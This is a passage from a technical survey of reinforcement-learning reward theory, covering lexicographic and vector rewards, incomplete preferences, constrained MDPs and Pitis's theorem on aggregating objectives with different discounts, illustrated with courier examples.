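−0.05λ + 0.95 > −0.1λ + 45,

so the penalty must exceed 44.05/0.05 = 881.

Now suppose the cautious option is only slightly safer, with a 90.05% probability of safety instead of 95%. It is still worth 1 if nothing goes wrong, so its utility is (−0.0995, 0.9005). The gap in safety is now 0.0005, so the penalty must exceed 44.0995/0.0005, or about 88,200. A penalty of one million is too small once the gap falls below about 0.000044. For any finite penalty, there is an environment where the gap is small enough that the risky option scores higher, so choosing a penalty for a particular environment requires some idea of how small its gaps are.

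Even in one environment, the penalty can rank inferior policies incorrectly. For example, we can add an idle option that is as safe as the original cautious one but worth nothing, and set the penalty to 1,000.

| Policy | Utility | Value with a penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | (−0.05, 0.95) | −49.05 |
| Idle | (−0.05, 0) | −50 |
| Cautious with probability 0.9, risky with 0.1 | (−0.055, 5.355) | −49.645 |
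| Risky | (−0.1, 45) | −55 |

The lexicographic order puts idling above the randomised policy, but the penalty reverses them. A penalty of 10,000 corrects this mistake but wrongly ranks a policy with a 0.1% chance of the risky option above idling. As the chance of the risky option shrinks, the loss of safety shrinks towards zero, while the advantage of caution over idling stays close to 0.95. Every penalty therefore wrongly ranks some randomised policy above idling.

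A large enough penalty correctly ranks all deterministic stationary policies, because there are only finitely many pairs to compare. Here the penalty must exceed 900, the threshold for ranking idling above the risky option. If the risky and cautious options are the only ones available, a penalty above 881 correctly ranks randomised policies too, because more caution then always means more safety.

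### Sets of acceptable policies

A designer may have in mind a task that isn't defined by rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. They assume a finite environment, a fixed discount, deterministic stationary policies, and values from a given starting state. For each kind, they prove that in some environment there is a task that no Markov reward can express. Some tasks remain inexpressible even if the designer can also choose the discount or the transition probabilities.

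In the example that Bowling and colleagues call steady-state, the agent stays in its starting state as long as it takes action a₂ there. The only acceptable policy takes a₂ in that state and a₁ in the other. No reward can make this policy better than always taking a₂, because the two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their assumption that we compare policies only by the lotteries they produce. This task violates that assumption, so vector rewards can't express it either.

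In the entailment example, the right action in one state depends on the action in the other. Suppose a courier alternates between morning and evening rounds and can take the lane or the main road on each. The acceptable policies are the two that use different routes in the morning and the evening. The route doesn't affect which round comes next, so the value of a policy is the sum of a morning part and an evening part. For any reward,

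V(lane, main) + V(main, lane) = V(lane, lane) + V(main, main),

where the morning route comes first. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger.

Bowling and colleagues show that this task violates temporal γ-indifference. In the evening, the courier should prefer whichever route, the lane or the main road, was not used that morning. If the courier would prefer one route for an evening round on its own, having used that route in the morning reverses the preference. Adding the morning's route to the state removes the conflict.

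Whether a scalar reward suffices can also depend on how strictly we define success. If the only unacceptable policy is to take the main road twice, no reward can make exactly the other three policies optimal, because both routes would have to be optimal in both rounds, and then taking the main road twice would be optimal too. But if the acceptable policies only have to earn more reward than the unacceptable one, a slightly lower reward for the main road is enough.

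Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a Markov reward expressing a task or shows that none exists. Given a set of acceptable policies, it computes how often each one is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. It does the same for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then uses a linear program to find a reward that makes the acceptable policies equally good and better than these neighbours by the widest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no such reward exists.

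They ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under almost all conditions, some sets had no suitable reward, and fewer sets had one when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Sets without a suitable reward therefore also occur outside specially built examples, although these random tasks may not resemble the tasks people want done.

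A task can also have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. Abel and colleagues prove this even for finite collections of environments with the same states and actions. The problem does not arise for a lexicographic optimum in a finite collection of discounted processes, because we could use the largest penalty that any of them requires.

### Several rewards with thresholds

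Two rewards can solve the alternating courier problem if a policy is acceptable when its discounted total meets a minimum on each reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives a solution with a discount of 0.9. In terms of the courier, the main road has a reward of (1, −1) and the lane has a reward of (0, 0), and a policy's discounted total must be at least 2 on the first coordinate and at least −8 on the second.

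| Main road taken | Value | Reaches both minimums |
|---|---|---|
| Morning and evening | (10, −10) | no |
| Morning only | (5.26, −5.26) | yes |
| Evening only | (4.74, −4.74) | yes |
| Never | (0, 0) | no |

Miura describes each policy by a vector of its expected discounted visits to each combination of state and action. Every expected reward is a linear function of this vector, so each minimum restricts the acceptable policies to one side of a flat boundary. For finite sets of acceptable and unacceptable policies, this leads to two exact conditions:

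- A single reward with a minimum separates the sets if and only if no weighted average of acceptable vectors equals a weighted average of unacceptable ones.
- Several rewards with minimums separate them if and only if no unacceptable vector is a weighted average of acceptable ones. One reward per unacceptable policy is then enough, and fewer may do.

The courier's task fails the condition for a single reward because the two acceptable vectors have the same midpoint as the two unacceptable ones. It meets the condition for several rewards, as does every task with only deterministic policies, provided no acceptable policy has the same visits as an unacceptable one. This is because the vector of a deterministic policy is a corner of the set of possible vectors, so it can't be an average of other vectors in the set.

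This approach cannot exclude some unwanted randomised policies. A courier who tosses a fair coin to choose the route for each round has a value of (5, −5), which meets both minimums, even though the courier takes the same route twice on half of all days. No set of rewards and minimums can accept the two good policies and exclude this one, because its vector is exactly halfway between theirs.

A lexicographic reward couldn't express the task even for deterministic policies. If both acceptable policies were optimal, both routes would be optimal on both rounds, just as with a scalar reward.

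### Which rankings of all policies a scalar reward can express

Skalse and Abate define a task as a ranking of all policies, including randomised ones. They do this because a learner rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, and the reward must therefore also rank the inferior policies the learner might find.

They consider tasks with k rewards R₁, …, R_k in a fixed environment with a fixed discount, where the ranking depends only on the expected discounted totals J₁, …, J_k. If any scalar Markov reward gives the same ranking, then so does some weighted sum

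w₁R₁ + … + w_kR_k.

The converse holds because a weighted sum is itself a Markov reward. So a ranking has a scalar reward exactly when some weighted sum gives that ranking.

The proof again uses each policy's discounted visits. It starts from a policy that gives every action a positive probability, so that we can shift its visits slightly in any direction the environment allows. If a shift leaves J₁, …, J_k unchanged, the old and new policies rank equally, so the scalar reward must give them the same total. A linear function that stays constant whenever J₁, …, J_k all stay constant is a weighted sum of them, up to an added constant. Skalse and Abate compare this with the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if it depends only on their expected values.

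They apply the result to four ways of combining rewards.

| Policies ranked by | Exceptions for which a scalar reward is enough |
|---|---|
| Totals in lexicographic order | Any two rewards that don't treat all policies as equal rank them identically or in exactly opposite orders |
| The lowest total | One reward's total is never above any other's |
| The number of thresholds reached | For each threshold, either all policies reach it or none do |
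| The second total if the first reaches a threshold, otherwise the first | The rewards rank policies identically, or all policies reach the threshold, or none do |

The lexicographic condition explains the example with the idle option. With only the risky and cautious options, safety and value rank policies in opposite orders, so one reward is enough. With the idle option added, the two orders are no longer opposite.

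The condition for the lowest total is stricter than necessary. Suppose a second reward is always twice the first, and their totals can be positive or negative. The second total is higher than the first when both are positive and lower when both are negative, so neither is always the lowest. But the lowest total still rises whenever the first total does, so the first reward alone gives the right ranking.

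### Risk aversion and the ability to return

Risk aversion causes a different difficulty. Suppose a courier wants to maximise the expected square root of total pay, and can choose at the end of the day between 3 for certain and an even chance of 8 or nothing. With no earnings so far, the certain 3 is better, because √3 ≈ 1.73 and ½√8 ≈ 1.41. With 100 already earned, the gamble is better, because ½√108 + ½√100 ≈ 10.20 and √103 ≈ 10.15. If the state doesn't record earlier pay, no Markov reward can make this the only optimal behaviour.

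These preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, since they maximise the expected value of a utility. They violate memorylessness, so vector rewards wouldn't help either.

Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards have the same discount, which is at least 0.5, and rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same way, then the total of one is a positive multiple of the total of the other plus a constant. For example, the logarithm of one Markov reward's total cannot be the total of another Markov reward, unless the first reward treats all policies as equally good.

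The condition covers all sequences, including those that the environment makes impossible. In a single known environment, a scalar reward can suffice even when the condition isn't met. If the environment is a tree, only one route leads to each state, so the state determines the history. We can then choose the last step's reward to give each trajectory any total. Skalse and Abate consider this case less relevant because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward might not work in another one.

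Skalse and Abate make the same point about modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do. Suppose the courier must always be able to return to the depot, whether or not they ever do. For each map, an ordinary reward can express this task by penalising every street from which there is no way back. If the town reverses a one-way street, the list of penalised streets may change. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal reward has an ordinary equivalent in each environment, so a scalar reward suffices for a modal task when the environment is known. They also prove that no single ordinary reward works in all environments unless the modal reward is vacuous, but this is true by definition, because "vacuous" means that some ordinary reward gives the same ranking in every environment.

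### Other ways to specify an objective

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 methods of specifying an objective. They count one method as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can. The objective may differ between environments, so the comparison doesn't require one reward that works in all of them.

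Discounted Markov rewards can't express some simple goals because their values change continuously with the policy. Suppose a waiting courier sets off with probability ε at each step, and the only goal is to deliver eventually. Every positive ε is equally good, because the courier is certain to set off at some point, but ε = 0 is worse. A value that changes continuously and is the same for all positive ε must also be the same at ε = 0.

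Linear temporal logic can express the goal of eventual delivery. It describes a task with a formula that is true or false of a whole trajectory, and ranks policies by the probability that the formula is true. In a deterministic environment, that probability is 0 or 1 for every deterministic policy, so temporal logic can't put three such policies in strict order. Long-run average rewards can also express the goal, but they can't distinguish policies that differ only at the beginning. Subramani and colleagues found that each of five approaches can express a ranking the other four can't. The five are temporal logic, average rewards, reward machines (which give the reward a finite memory), nonlinear functions of the expected discounted total, and rewards with an added term for how the policy randomises.

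Subramani and colleagues prove that some lexicographic rankings of policies cannot be expressed by any assignment of numbers to policies. The example with the idle option shows why. For each probability of choosing the risky option strictly between 0 and 1, the courier can divide the rest between being cautious and being idle, which gives policies with the same safety and a whole range of values. Numbers that matched the ranking would need a separate interval for each of these probabilities, which is impossible for the same reason as in the lexicographic order of the plane. Finite penalties therefore fail in that example because no formula that gives each policy one number, whether or not it is a weighted sum, can rank all the randomised policies correctly.

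With enough reward functions, an ordering over vectors of their expected totals can express every ranking of stationary policies that depends only on the trajectories the policies produce. The proof uses one reward function for each combination of state, action and next state. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions would need 400 of them, and Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that optimising so many may be infeasible.

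The result also depends on the policies being stationary. A courier who tosses a coin only in the morning and takes the other route in the evening always uses different routes on the same day, unlike the courier who tosses a coin before every round. But both take each route equally often on each round, so every Markov reward gives them the same expected total, however many rewards we use.

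## Vectors from incomplete preferences, and constraints on expected values

Lexicographic vectors arise when continuity fails but every two lotteries remain comparable. Vectors also arise when someone can't compare certain lotteries, like the person torn between a job abroad and one near their parents. As McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) note in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it "very dubious" whether assuming completeness was appropriate. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, gave the first systematic theory without it, and considered completeness the one axiom that is hard to accept even as an ideal of rationality.

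### One utility that never contradicts a preference

Aumann looked for a linear utility u that satisfies

if A ≻ B, then u(A) > u(B).

This representation is one-way because u(A) can be greater than u(B) when the person has no preference between A and B. Suppose a courier prefers one option to another only if it offers more of either medicines delivered or pay, and no less of the other. The sum of the two is then a one-way utility. It is 3 for (3, 0) and 5 for (0, 5), although the courier can't rank these options. The courier can still use the sum to choose, because they won't prefer any available option to the one with the highest sum.

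For finitely many outcomes, a one-way utility exists if preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a weak form of continuity. The weak form requires that if αA + (1−α)B is better than C for every positive α, then C is not better than B. Lexicographic preferences violate it because (α, 0) ranks above (0, 1) for every positive α, but (0, 1) ranks above (0, 0).

In a 1964 correction, Aumann reported that one theorem in the original paper was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or if the continuity assumption is stronger.

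Fishburn (1975), in *Bounded One-Way Expected Utility*, showed that one-way utilities don't require transitive preferences, only preferences without cycles. The courier who treats two risks as equal when they differ by at most 1 percentage point has intransitive indifference. If the courier cares only about risk, the negative of the risk is still a one-way utility. If the courier uses rewards to break ties, the preferences form a cycle and no one-way utility exists.

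### When every utility has to agree

A one-way utility loses the difference between preferring an option and being unable to compare it. A set of utilities can preserve that difference. In an expected multi-utility representation,

A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in the set U.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that such a set exists if the outcomes form a compact metric space, as any finite set of outcomes does, and preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness. The set is unique up to changes that can't affect unanimity, such as adding a weighted sum of utilities already in it.

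With two utilities, each lottery has a vector, as in the lexicographic case, but the vectors are compared differently. The risky and cautious options in the Safety First example have utility vectors (−0.10, 45) and (−0.05, 0.95). A lexicographic order ranks the cautious option higher. Under unanimity, the two options are incomparable, because the cautious one is higher on the first coordinate and the risky one is higher on the second.

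Without completeness, continuity can't require that some mixture of the best and worst of three options be exactly as good as the middle one. Under unanimity, (1, 1) is better than (1, 0), which is better than (0, 0), but every mixture of (1, 1) and (0, 0) has two equal coordinates, so none is exactly as good as (1, 0). McCarthy and colleagues instead require, following Aumann's paper, that if αA + (1−α)B is better than C for every positive α, then B is at least as good as C.

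For finitely many outcomes, the proof is geometric. As in the proof of Hausner's theorem, the preference between two lotteries depends only on the difference between their probabilities. The differences that make a lottery at least as good form a convex cone, because adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another. Continuity ensures that the cone contains its boundary. Any such cone is the region where certain linear functions are all nonnegative, and these functions are the utilities in U.

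In a two-dimensional lexicographic order, the improvements are the vectors (x, y) with x > 0 and those with x = 0 and y ≥ 0. This region excludes the half of its boundary where x = 0 and y < 0. The only linear functions that are nonnegative on the region are multiples of x, so requiring them all to agree on a comparison would ignore y. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) derives the usual representation for several attributes from such functions and shows that this derivation is impossible for a set of lexicographic preferences.

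A further difficulty is that there are infinitely many trajectories. McCarthy and colleagues prove that their continuity condition is still sufficient if the space of lotteries has countable dimension, but that it can fail to be in every space of uncountable dimension. The courier's trajectories are countable, so the theorem covers all lotteries over finitely many of them.

### What memorylessness would add

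The sequential theorems don't cover incomplete preferences. Bowling and colleagues mention Aumann's alternative but assume completeness, as do Shakerinava and colleagues. Jonsson allows incomplete preferences, but over streams of rewards that are already given. There appears to be no published memoryless version of the multi-utility theorem, but we can derive one for finitely many utilities.

Suppose d utilities represent the preferences, each is 0 for the empty trajectory, and none is a weighted sum of the others. Let e be a nonterminal event. By memorylessness, if L is at least as good as M on every utility, then e·L is at least as good as e·M on every utility. Each uᵢ(e·L) must therefore be a constant plus a sum of u₁(L), …, u_d(L) with nonnegative weights. This gives the familiar rule

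u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) u(τ),

where no entry of Γ(e) is negative. Memorylessness also allows us to remove e from both lotteries without changing their ranking, so the inverse of Γ(e) can't have negative entries either. Only matrices with exactly one positive entry in each row and column, and zeros elsewhere, meet both requirements.

An event can therefore rescale each utility separately, but one utility can't contribute to another as it can in the lexicographic case. The contract that pays 50 for each later delivery shows why. Suppose one continuation has one more delivery than another but 30 less in pay. The courier can't compare them before signing. After signing, the first continuation has one more delivery and 20 more in pay, so the courier now prefers it. Under a lexicographic order that ranks deliveries first, the courier would have preferred it even before signing.

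An event can also exchange utilities. If two business partners swap routes, each gets the income the other would have had. A plan that was at least as good as another for both partners still is after the swap.

### A set of policies instead of one best value

With incomplete preferences, we look for undominated policies, those that no available policy improves on. There can be very many of them. If the courier chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1) every day for 20 days and both coordinates have a discount of ½, the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible plans all have different totals. The two coordinates of the total add up to the same number for every plan, so no plan dominates another.

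A policy can choose an undominated option in every state and still be dominated overall. Suppose a coin toss sends the courier to the north or the south. In the north, the options are worth (4, 0) and (0, 1), and in the south they are worth (1, 0) and (0, 4). Neither option dominates the other in either place. But taking (0, 1) in the north and (1, 0) in the south has an expected value of (0.5, 0.5), while the opposite choices have an expected value of (2, 2).

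We can avoid such mistakes by choosing positive weights for the utilities and maximising the same weighted sum everywhere. The sum is a one-way utility, so the result is undominated. In a finite discounted process, different weights can produce every undominated value if policies may randomise.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recommend computing policies for many utilities and letting the user choose between them. They describe a mining company that can carry on as usual or commit most of its workers to exploration, at the risk of breaking its contracts. The managers don't know how much a broken contract would harm the company's reputation. Suppose that carrying on is worth 100, and exploring has an even chance of yielding 300 or 40. If a yield of 40 also means a penalty of 20 and reputational harm h, exploring is worth

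½ × 300 + ½ × (40 − 20 − h) = 160 − h/2.

This is more than 100 exactly when h is below 120. If the managers think h could be either 50 or 200, neither policy is better under both estimates. Existing algorithms can train a single neural network that takes h as an input, so the company wouldn't need to train a new one for each value.

### Maximising one total while limiting others

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected total of each other reward at or above a given minimum. For example, a government might maximise economic output while keeping the expected number of infections below a limit.

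Bowling and colleagues argue that such objectives can violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In their example, an agent chooses L or R twice, which gives four possible histories.

| History | Total r₁ | Total r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The agent maximises expected r₁ but requires expected r₂ to be at least 0. It prefers any lottery that meets this limit to any that doesn't.

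Independence fails when A is an even chance of RL or RR and B is LL for certain. A has expected totals of (0.5, 0) and meets the limit, while B has (1, −1) and doesn't, so A is better. Mixing each with RR in equal proportions gives expected totals of (0.25, 0.5) for the mixture with A and (0.5, 0) for the mixture with B. Both mixtures meet the limit, but the one with B has the higher r₁, so the preference reverses.

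The reversal makes the agent change plans. Suppose a coin toss either gives the agent RR or lets it choose between A and B. Before the toss, the best plan is to choose B if given the choice, because the chance of RR keeps the expected value within the limit. If the toss then gives the agent the choice, it prefers A, because B on its own violates the limit.

The published example for continuity contains a mistake. A is the same as before, B is an even chance of LR or RR, and C is RR, which the paper calls infeasible. According to the table, RR meets the limit and is exactly as good as B, so continuity holds in this case. Using LR as C instead fixes the example. The expected totals are then (0.5, 0) for A, (0, 0) for B and (0, −1) for C, so A is better than B and B is better than C. Any mixture of A and C that gives C a positive chance violates the limit and is worse than B. If C has no chance,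 the mixture is A, which is better than B, so no mixture is exactly as good as B.

### Why the best policy may need to randomise

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example with two states, left and right. From the left state, the agent can stay, with a reward of 0 on both r₀ and r₁, or move right, with a reward of 1 on r₀ and −1 on r₁. In the right state it can only stay, with a reward of 1 on both. The discount is 0, so only the first step counts. The agent maximises expected r₀ and must keep expected r₁ at 0 or above.

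Let β be the probability of starting on the left and p the probability of staying there. The expected rewards are

r₀: β(1−p) + 1 − β, and r₁: −β(1−p) + 1 − β.

Moving right more often raises r₀ and lowers r₁, so the agent should move right as often as the limit allows. If β is above ½, the best p is (2β − 1)/β.

| Chance of starting on the left | Best chance of staying there | Expected r₀ | Best r₀ without randomising |
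|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When β is strictly between ½ and 1, randomising doubles the expected r₀. The best behaviour on the left also depends on how likely the agent was to start on the right, even though the agent now knows it didn't start there. No policy is best for every starting distribution, whereas a lexicographic MDP with multipliers below 1 has a uniformly optimal policy.

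For a given starting distribution and a common discount, any policy that uses the whole history can be matched by a stationary policy that does equally well. We construct the stationary policy by choosing each action in a state as often as the original policy does, with each visit weighted by its discount. The constrained problem then becomes a linear program whose variables are these discounted visit counts.

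Szepesvári notes that randomised policies can be hard to justify in practice. If a company rolls a die to choose what each customer sees on its website, it may struggle to explain or reproduce its decisions. But requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder. Suppose there are N towns and a courier earns 1 on each departure from home. A deterministic policy has a discounted total of 1/(1−γᴺ) exactly when it returns home every N steps, which means it visits every town once per trip. An upper and a lower limit can together force the total to equal this number. Deciding whether a deterministic policy meets both limits is therefore as hard as deciding whether such a round trip exists, and nobody knows an efficient general method for that.

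### Can a single reward replace the limit?

The usual way to turn a constrained problem into an unconstrained one is to maximise r₀ + λr₁, where λ sets the penalty for violating the limit. In the two-state case, moving right is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0. If λ is below 1, the agent always moves, and if λ is above 1, it always stays. At λ = 1, every policy is equally good, so this objective doesn't distinguish the policy we want from policies that violate the limit or give up r₀ unnecessarily.

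Szepesvári explains that this must happen whenever the constrained problem requires randomising, because an ordinary finite discounted MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. He compares the problem to rock, paper, scissors. If Bob chooses each option with equal probability, Alice gets the same expected result whatever she does, but she can prevent Bob from exploiting her only if she also chooses each option equally often. Algorithms for constrained problems therefore keep adjusting λ as the policy changes.

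On a narrow reading of the reward hypothesis, a single reward is enough for any problem we want an agent to solve. Constrained MDPs directly challenge this reading. Szepesvári also considers a weaker reading, in which the hypothesis is advice to concentrate on problems with one objective because the field will progress fastest that way. The two-state case is not evidence against that advice.

Bowling and colleagues respond that constrained objectives don't always qualify as goals, because they violate the axioms. This response is convincing if the limit is just a convenient way to express concern about outcomes. A limit of one expected accident treats one certain accident the same as a 0.1% chance of a thousand, and few people would choose that rule for its own sake. The response is less convincing when a law or contract restricts an average. If the restriction applies to a company's actual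 emissions over a year, we can include the yearly total in the outcome and give totals above the cap a low utility. The four axioms then hold, but the state has to record emissions so far.

### The dispute over whether reward is enough

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward". Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). Shakerinava and colleagues summarise the reply as arguing that scalar rewards can encourage unsafe or undesirable behaviour where safety is critical.

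Both claims could be true, because an agent might learn to perceive, plan and use language by maximising one number even if representing its designers' preferences takes several. Bowling and colleagues therefore distinguish the 2021 proposal about intelligence from Sutton's older hypothesis about goals.

Having several aims doesn't refute the older hypothesis either. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If its designers' preferences satisfy the four axioms and memorylessness, one reward and one multiplier per event are enough, however many aims there are. Anyone who argues that several rewards are necessary must therefore reject at least one of these conditions.

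| Reason for using several rewards | Condition it denies |
|---|---|
| Some goods are incomparable | Completeness |
| Safety has absolute priority | Continuity |
| An expected total must stay within a limit | Independence, and often continuity |
| A nonlinear function scores the expected totals | Usually independence |
| A nonlinear function scores each trajectory's totals | Usually memorylessness |
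| The designers don't yet know the right weights | None |

Vamplew and colleagues distinguish the two nonlinear cases in their 2024 paper. Scoring expected totals is appropriate when the average over many episodes matters. Suppose the score is the lower of two expected totals. Then (10, 0) and (0, 10) both score 0, so they are equally good. Mixing each equally with (0, 10) gives (5, 5), which scores 5, and (0, 10), which scores 0. This violates independence, which requires the two mixtures to be equally good as well.

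Scoring each trajectory is appropriate when every episode matters in its own right. For example, Vamplew and colleagues suggest that an agent could aim for a target amount of a resource, with utility falling as the total moves away from the target. If the target is 5, another unit raises utility when the agent has 4 but lowers it when the agent already has 5. The agent may therefore need to include past rewards in its state.

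The mining company's problem belongs in the last row of the table. For any given estimate of the harm to its reputation, a single utility is enough. Several rewards are useful because they let the managers postpone choosing the weights, which is a practical advantage and doesn't contradict the reward hypothesis. Vamplew and colleagues correctly call their framework a strict generalisation of ordinary reinforcement learning, which is the special case with one untransformed reward, but this doesn't show that any particular goal needs the extra generality.

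*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) recommends using scalar rewards while keeping in mind what the axioms exclude, and remaining open to other ways of expressing goals. Its main example is the completeness axiom, which excludes incomparable goals. Happiness and justice may be incomparable, and it is unclear how to measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale.

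They also say that independence excludes risk-sensitive objectives. Independence does exclude the choices in the Allais paradox, but it allows maximising the expected square root of total pay. Bowling and colleagues discuss a different kind of risk sensitivity, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected total. Under this objective, an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1 should choose whichever reward it didn't get before, if the penalty on variance is large enough.

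Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a violation of temporal γ-indifference and propose adding information to the state. But the objective also violates independence. If the objective is the expected total minus four times the variance, a certain total of 2 is better than a certain total of 1. When each is mixed equally with a certain total of 1, the first mixture scores 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5 and the second scores 1, so the preference reverses. Recording the first reward lets the agent carry out the best policy, but these preferences still have no linear utility.

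## Preferences that depend on the past

A courier's preferences can satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity but still violate memorylessness. Every trajectory then has a scalar utility, but no assignment of one reward and one multiplier to each event reproduces those utilities. This can happen because the courier cares about two things and discounts them at different rates.

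### Two objectives with different discounts

Suppose the courier multiplies future pay by 0.9 per step and future rest by 0.5, and ranks lotteries by the expected sum of the two discounted totals. The courier can have either a bonus worth 6 in pay or an afternoon off worth 10 in rest.

| Uneventful steps beforehand | Bonus | Afternoon off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.86 | 2.5 |

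The courier prefers the afternoon off now but the bonus after one or two uneventful steps, which violates memorylessness. To value each option correctly relative to nothing, a scalar multiplier for the uneventful step would have to be 0.9 for the bonus and 0.5 for the afternoon off. To value the difference between the two correctly, it would have to be (5.4 − 5)/(6 − 10) = −0.1.

We can still write a recursion if we keep pay and rest apart. Let u₁ be the discounted total of pay and u₂ that of rest. Then

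u(e·τ) = r(e) + [0.9 0; 0 0.5] u(τ),

and the courier's utility is u₁ + u₂. The sum alone isn't enough for the recursion. A bonus worth 10 and an afternoon off worth 10 have the same sum, but one step earlier they are worth 9 and 5. The courier therefore needs a vector even though continuity holds and neither objective has priority over the other.

The same matrix would cause no reversal if the courier compared the vectors lexicographically. It can reverse a comparison of sums because it changes the size of differences in pay relative to differences in rest.

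### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis (2023) proved in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that, under a few plausible conditions, no way of combining the objectives avoids the problem.

The paper starts with someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount of 0.5, and a day of work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount of 0.9.

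| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But someone who adds up the values again tomorrow will want to play for one more day. If this happens every day, they never work, which is the worst plan in the table. No Markov reward can make the best plan strictly better than all the others, because there is only one state, and under any such reward some stationary policy does at least as well.

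As in the 2019 theorem, Pitis applies preferences to prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a policy. The conditions are:

- Each objective and the combined preference satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Each objective and the combined preference satisfy dynamic consistency, so taking an action doesn't change the ranking of plans for afterwards.
- Pareto indifference: if two prospects are equally good on every objective, they are equally good overall.
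- Unrestricted domain: there is a combined preference for every collection of objectives that meet the first two conditions.
- Sensitivity: for each objective, some change in it alone would change the combined preference.

No combined preference meets all of these conditions if there are three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two. Pareto indifference is a weak condition. It even lets an objective have negative weight in the combined preference, which Pitis considers appropriate if one of the people involved is a sociopath.

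For the proof, take two objectives with values V₁ and V₂. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ plus a constant. By dynamic consistency, an action has a multiplier γ₁ for objective 1, γ₂ for objective 2 and γ for the combined preference. Now compare two plans for after the action, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences between their values on the two objectives. We can calculate the combined difference before the action by discounting each objective and then adding, or by adding and then discounting:

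w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂ = γ (w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂).

If the plans tie only on objective 1, then γ = γ₂, and if they tie only on objective 2, then γ = γ₁. Both kinds of tie occur for some objectives. Suppose objective 1 ranks three policies Π, Λ and Ω from best to worst, and objective 2 ranks them in reverse. By continuity, each objective has a mixture of Π and Ω that ties with Λ, and Pitis chooses the objectives so that the two mixtures differ. Then γ, γ₁ and γ₂ must all be equal, but an unrestricted domain includes objectives with different discounts.

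If the discounts are equal, the theorem doesn't apply, and a weighted sum of the rewards works.

### Where the Markov assumption enters

The proof assumes that the past doesn't affect preferences, although none of these conditions mentions the past. It uses the same weights w₁ and w₂ before and after the action, and Harsanyi's theorem provides common weights only if the person can compare prospects that start in different states. Nobody chooses between such prospects, so Pitis imagines a choice from an earlier, hypothetical state, behind a veil of ignorance about where one will start. We then drop the hypothetical state, which is legitimate only if the past doesn't affect preferences. The proof also needs this assumption to treat the situation after an action as a new prospect.

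Without this assumption, the weights may depend on the history. Matching the two sides of the equation for every pair of plans then gives

γw₁′ = γ₁w₁ and γw₂′ = γ₂w₂,

where w₁′ and w₂′ are the weights after the action. Each objective's weight is multiplied by its own discount. Pitis proves that with these weights, all the conditions can hold for preferences that start from a given history.

In the example, play and work have equal weights on the first day, and weights of 0.5 and 0.9 on the second. A day of play earns 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, so playing is better only if the weight on play is more than 60% of the weight on work. This ratio is about 56% on the second day and keeps falling, so the person plays once and then works, as planned.

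The equations determine only the products γw₁′ and γw₂′, so we can double both weights and halve γ and still satisfy them. Pitis mentions setting γ to the highest individual discount, or making the weights add up to 1, but leaves the choice open as a normative question. The choice doesn't affect how someone ranks plans from the same history, because rescaling both weights preserves that ranking, but it does affect how good one history's prospects look compared with another's.

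The remedy also gives the first day's preferences permanent control. On day 100, the person may again feel that today's play matters as much as today's work, but play has almost no importance under the weights inherited from day 1. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship and proposes two compromises. The first resets the weights every N days, so the person plays once every N days. The second, historical discounting, averages the inherited and current weights, with shares η and 1 − η. If the combined discount is 0.9, any η above 0.9 leads the person to play on the first day only.

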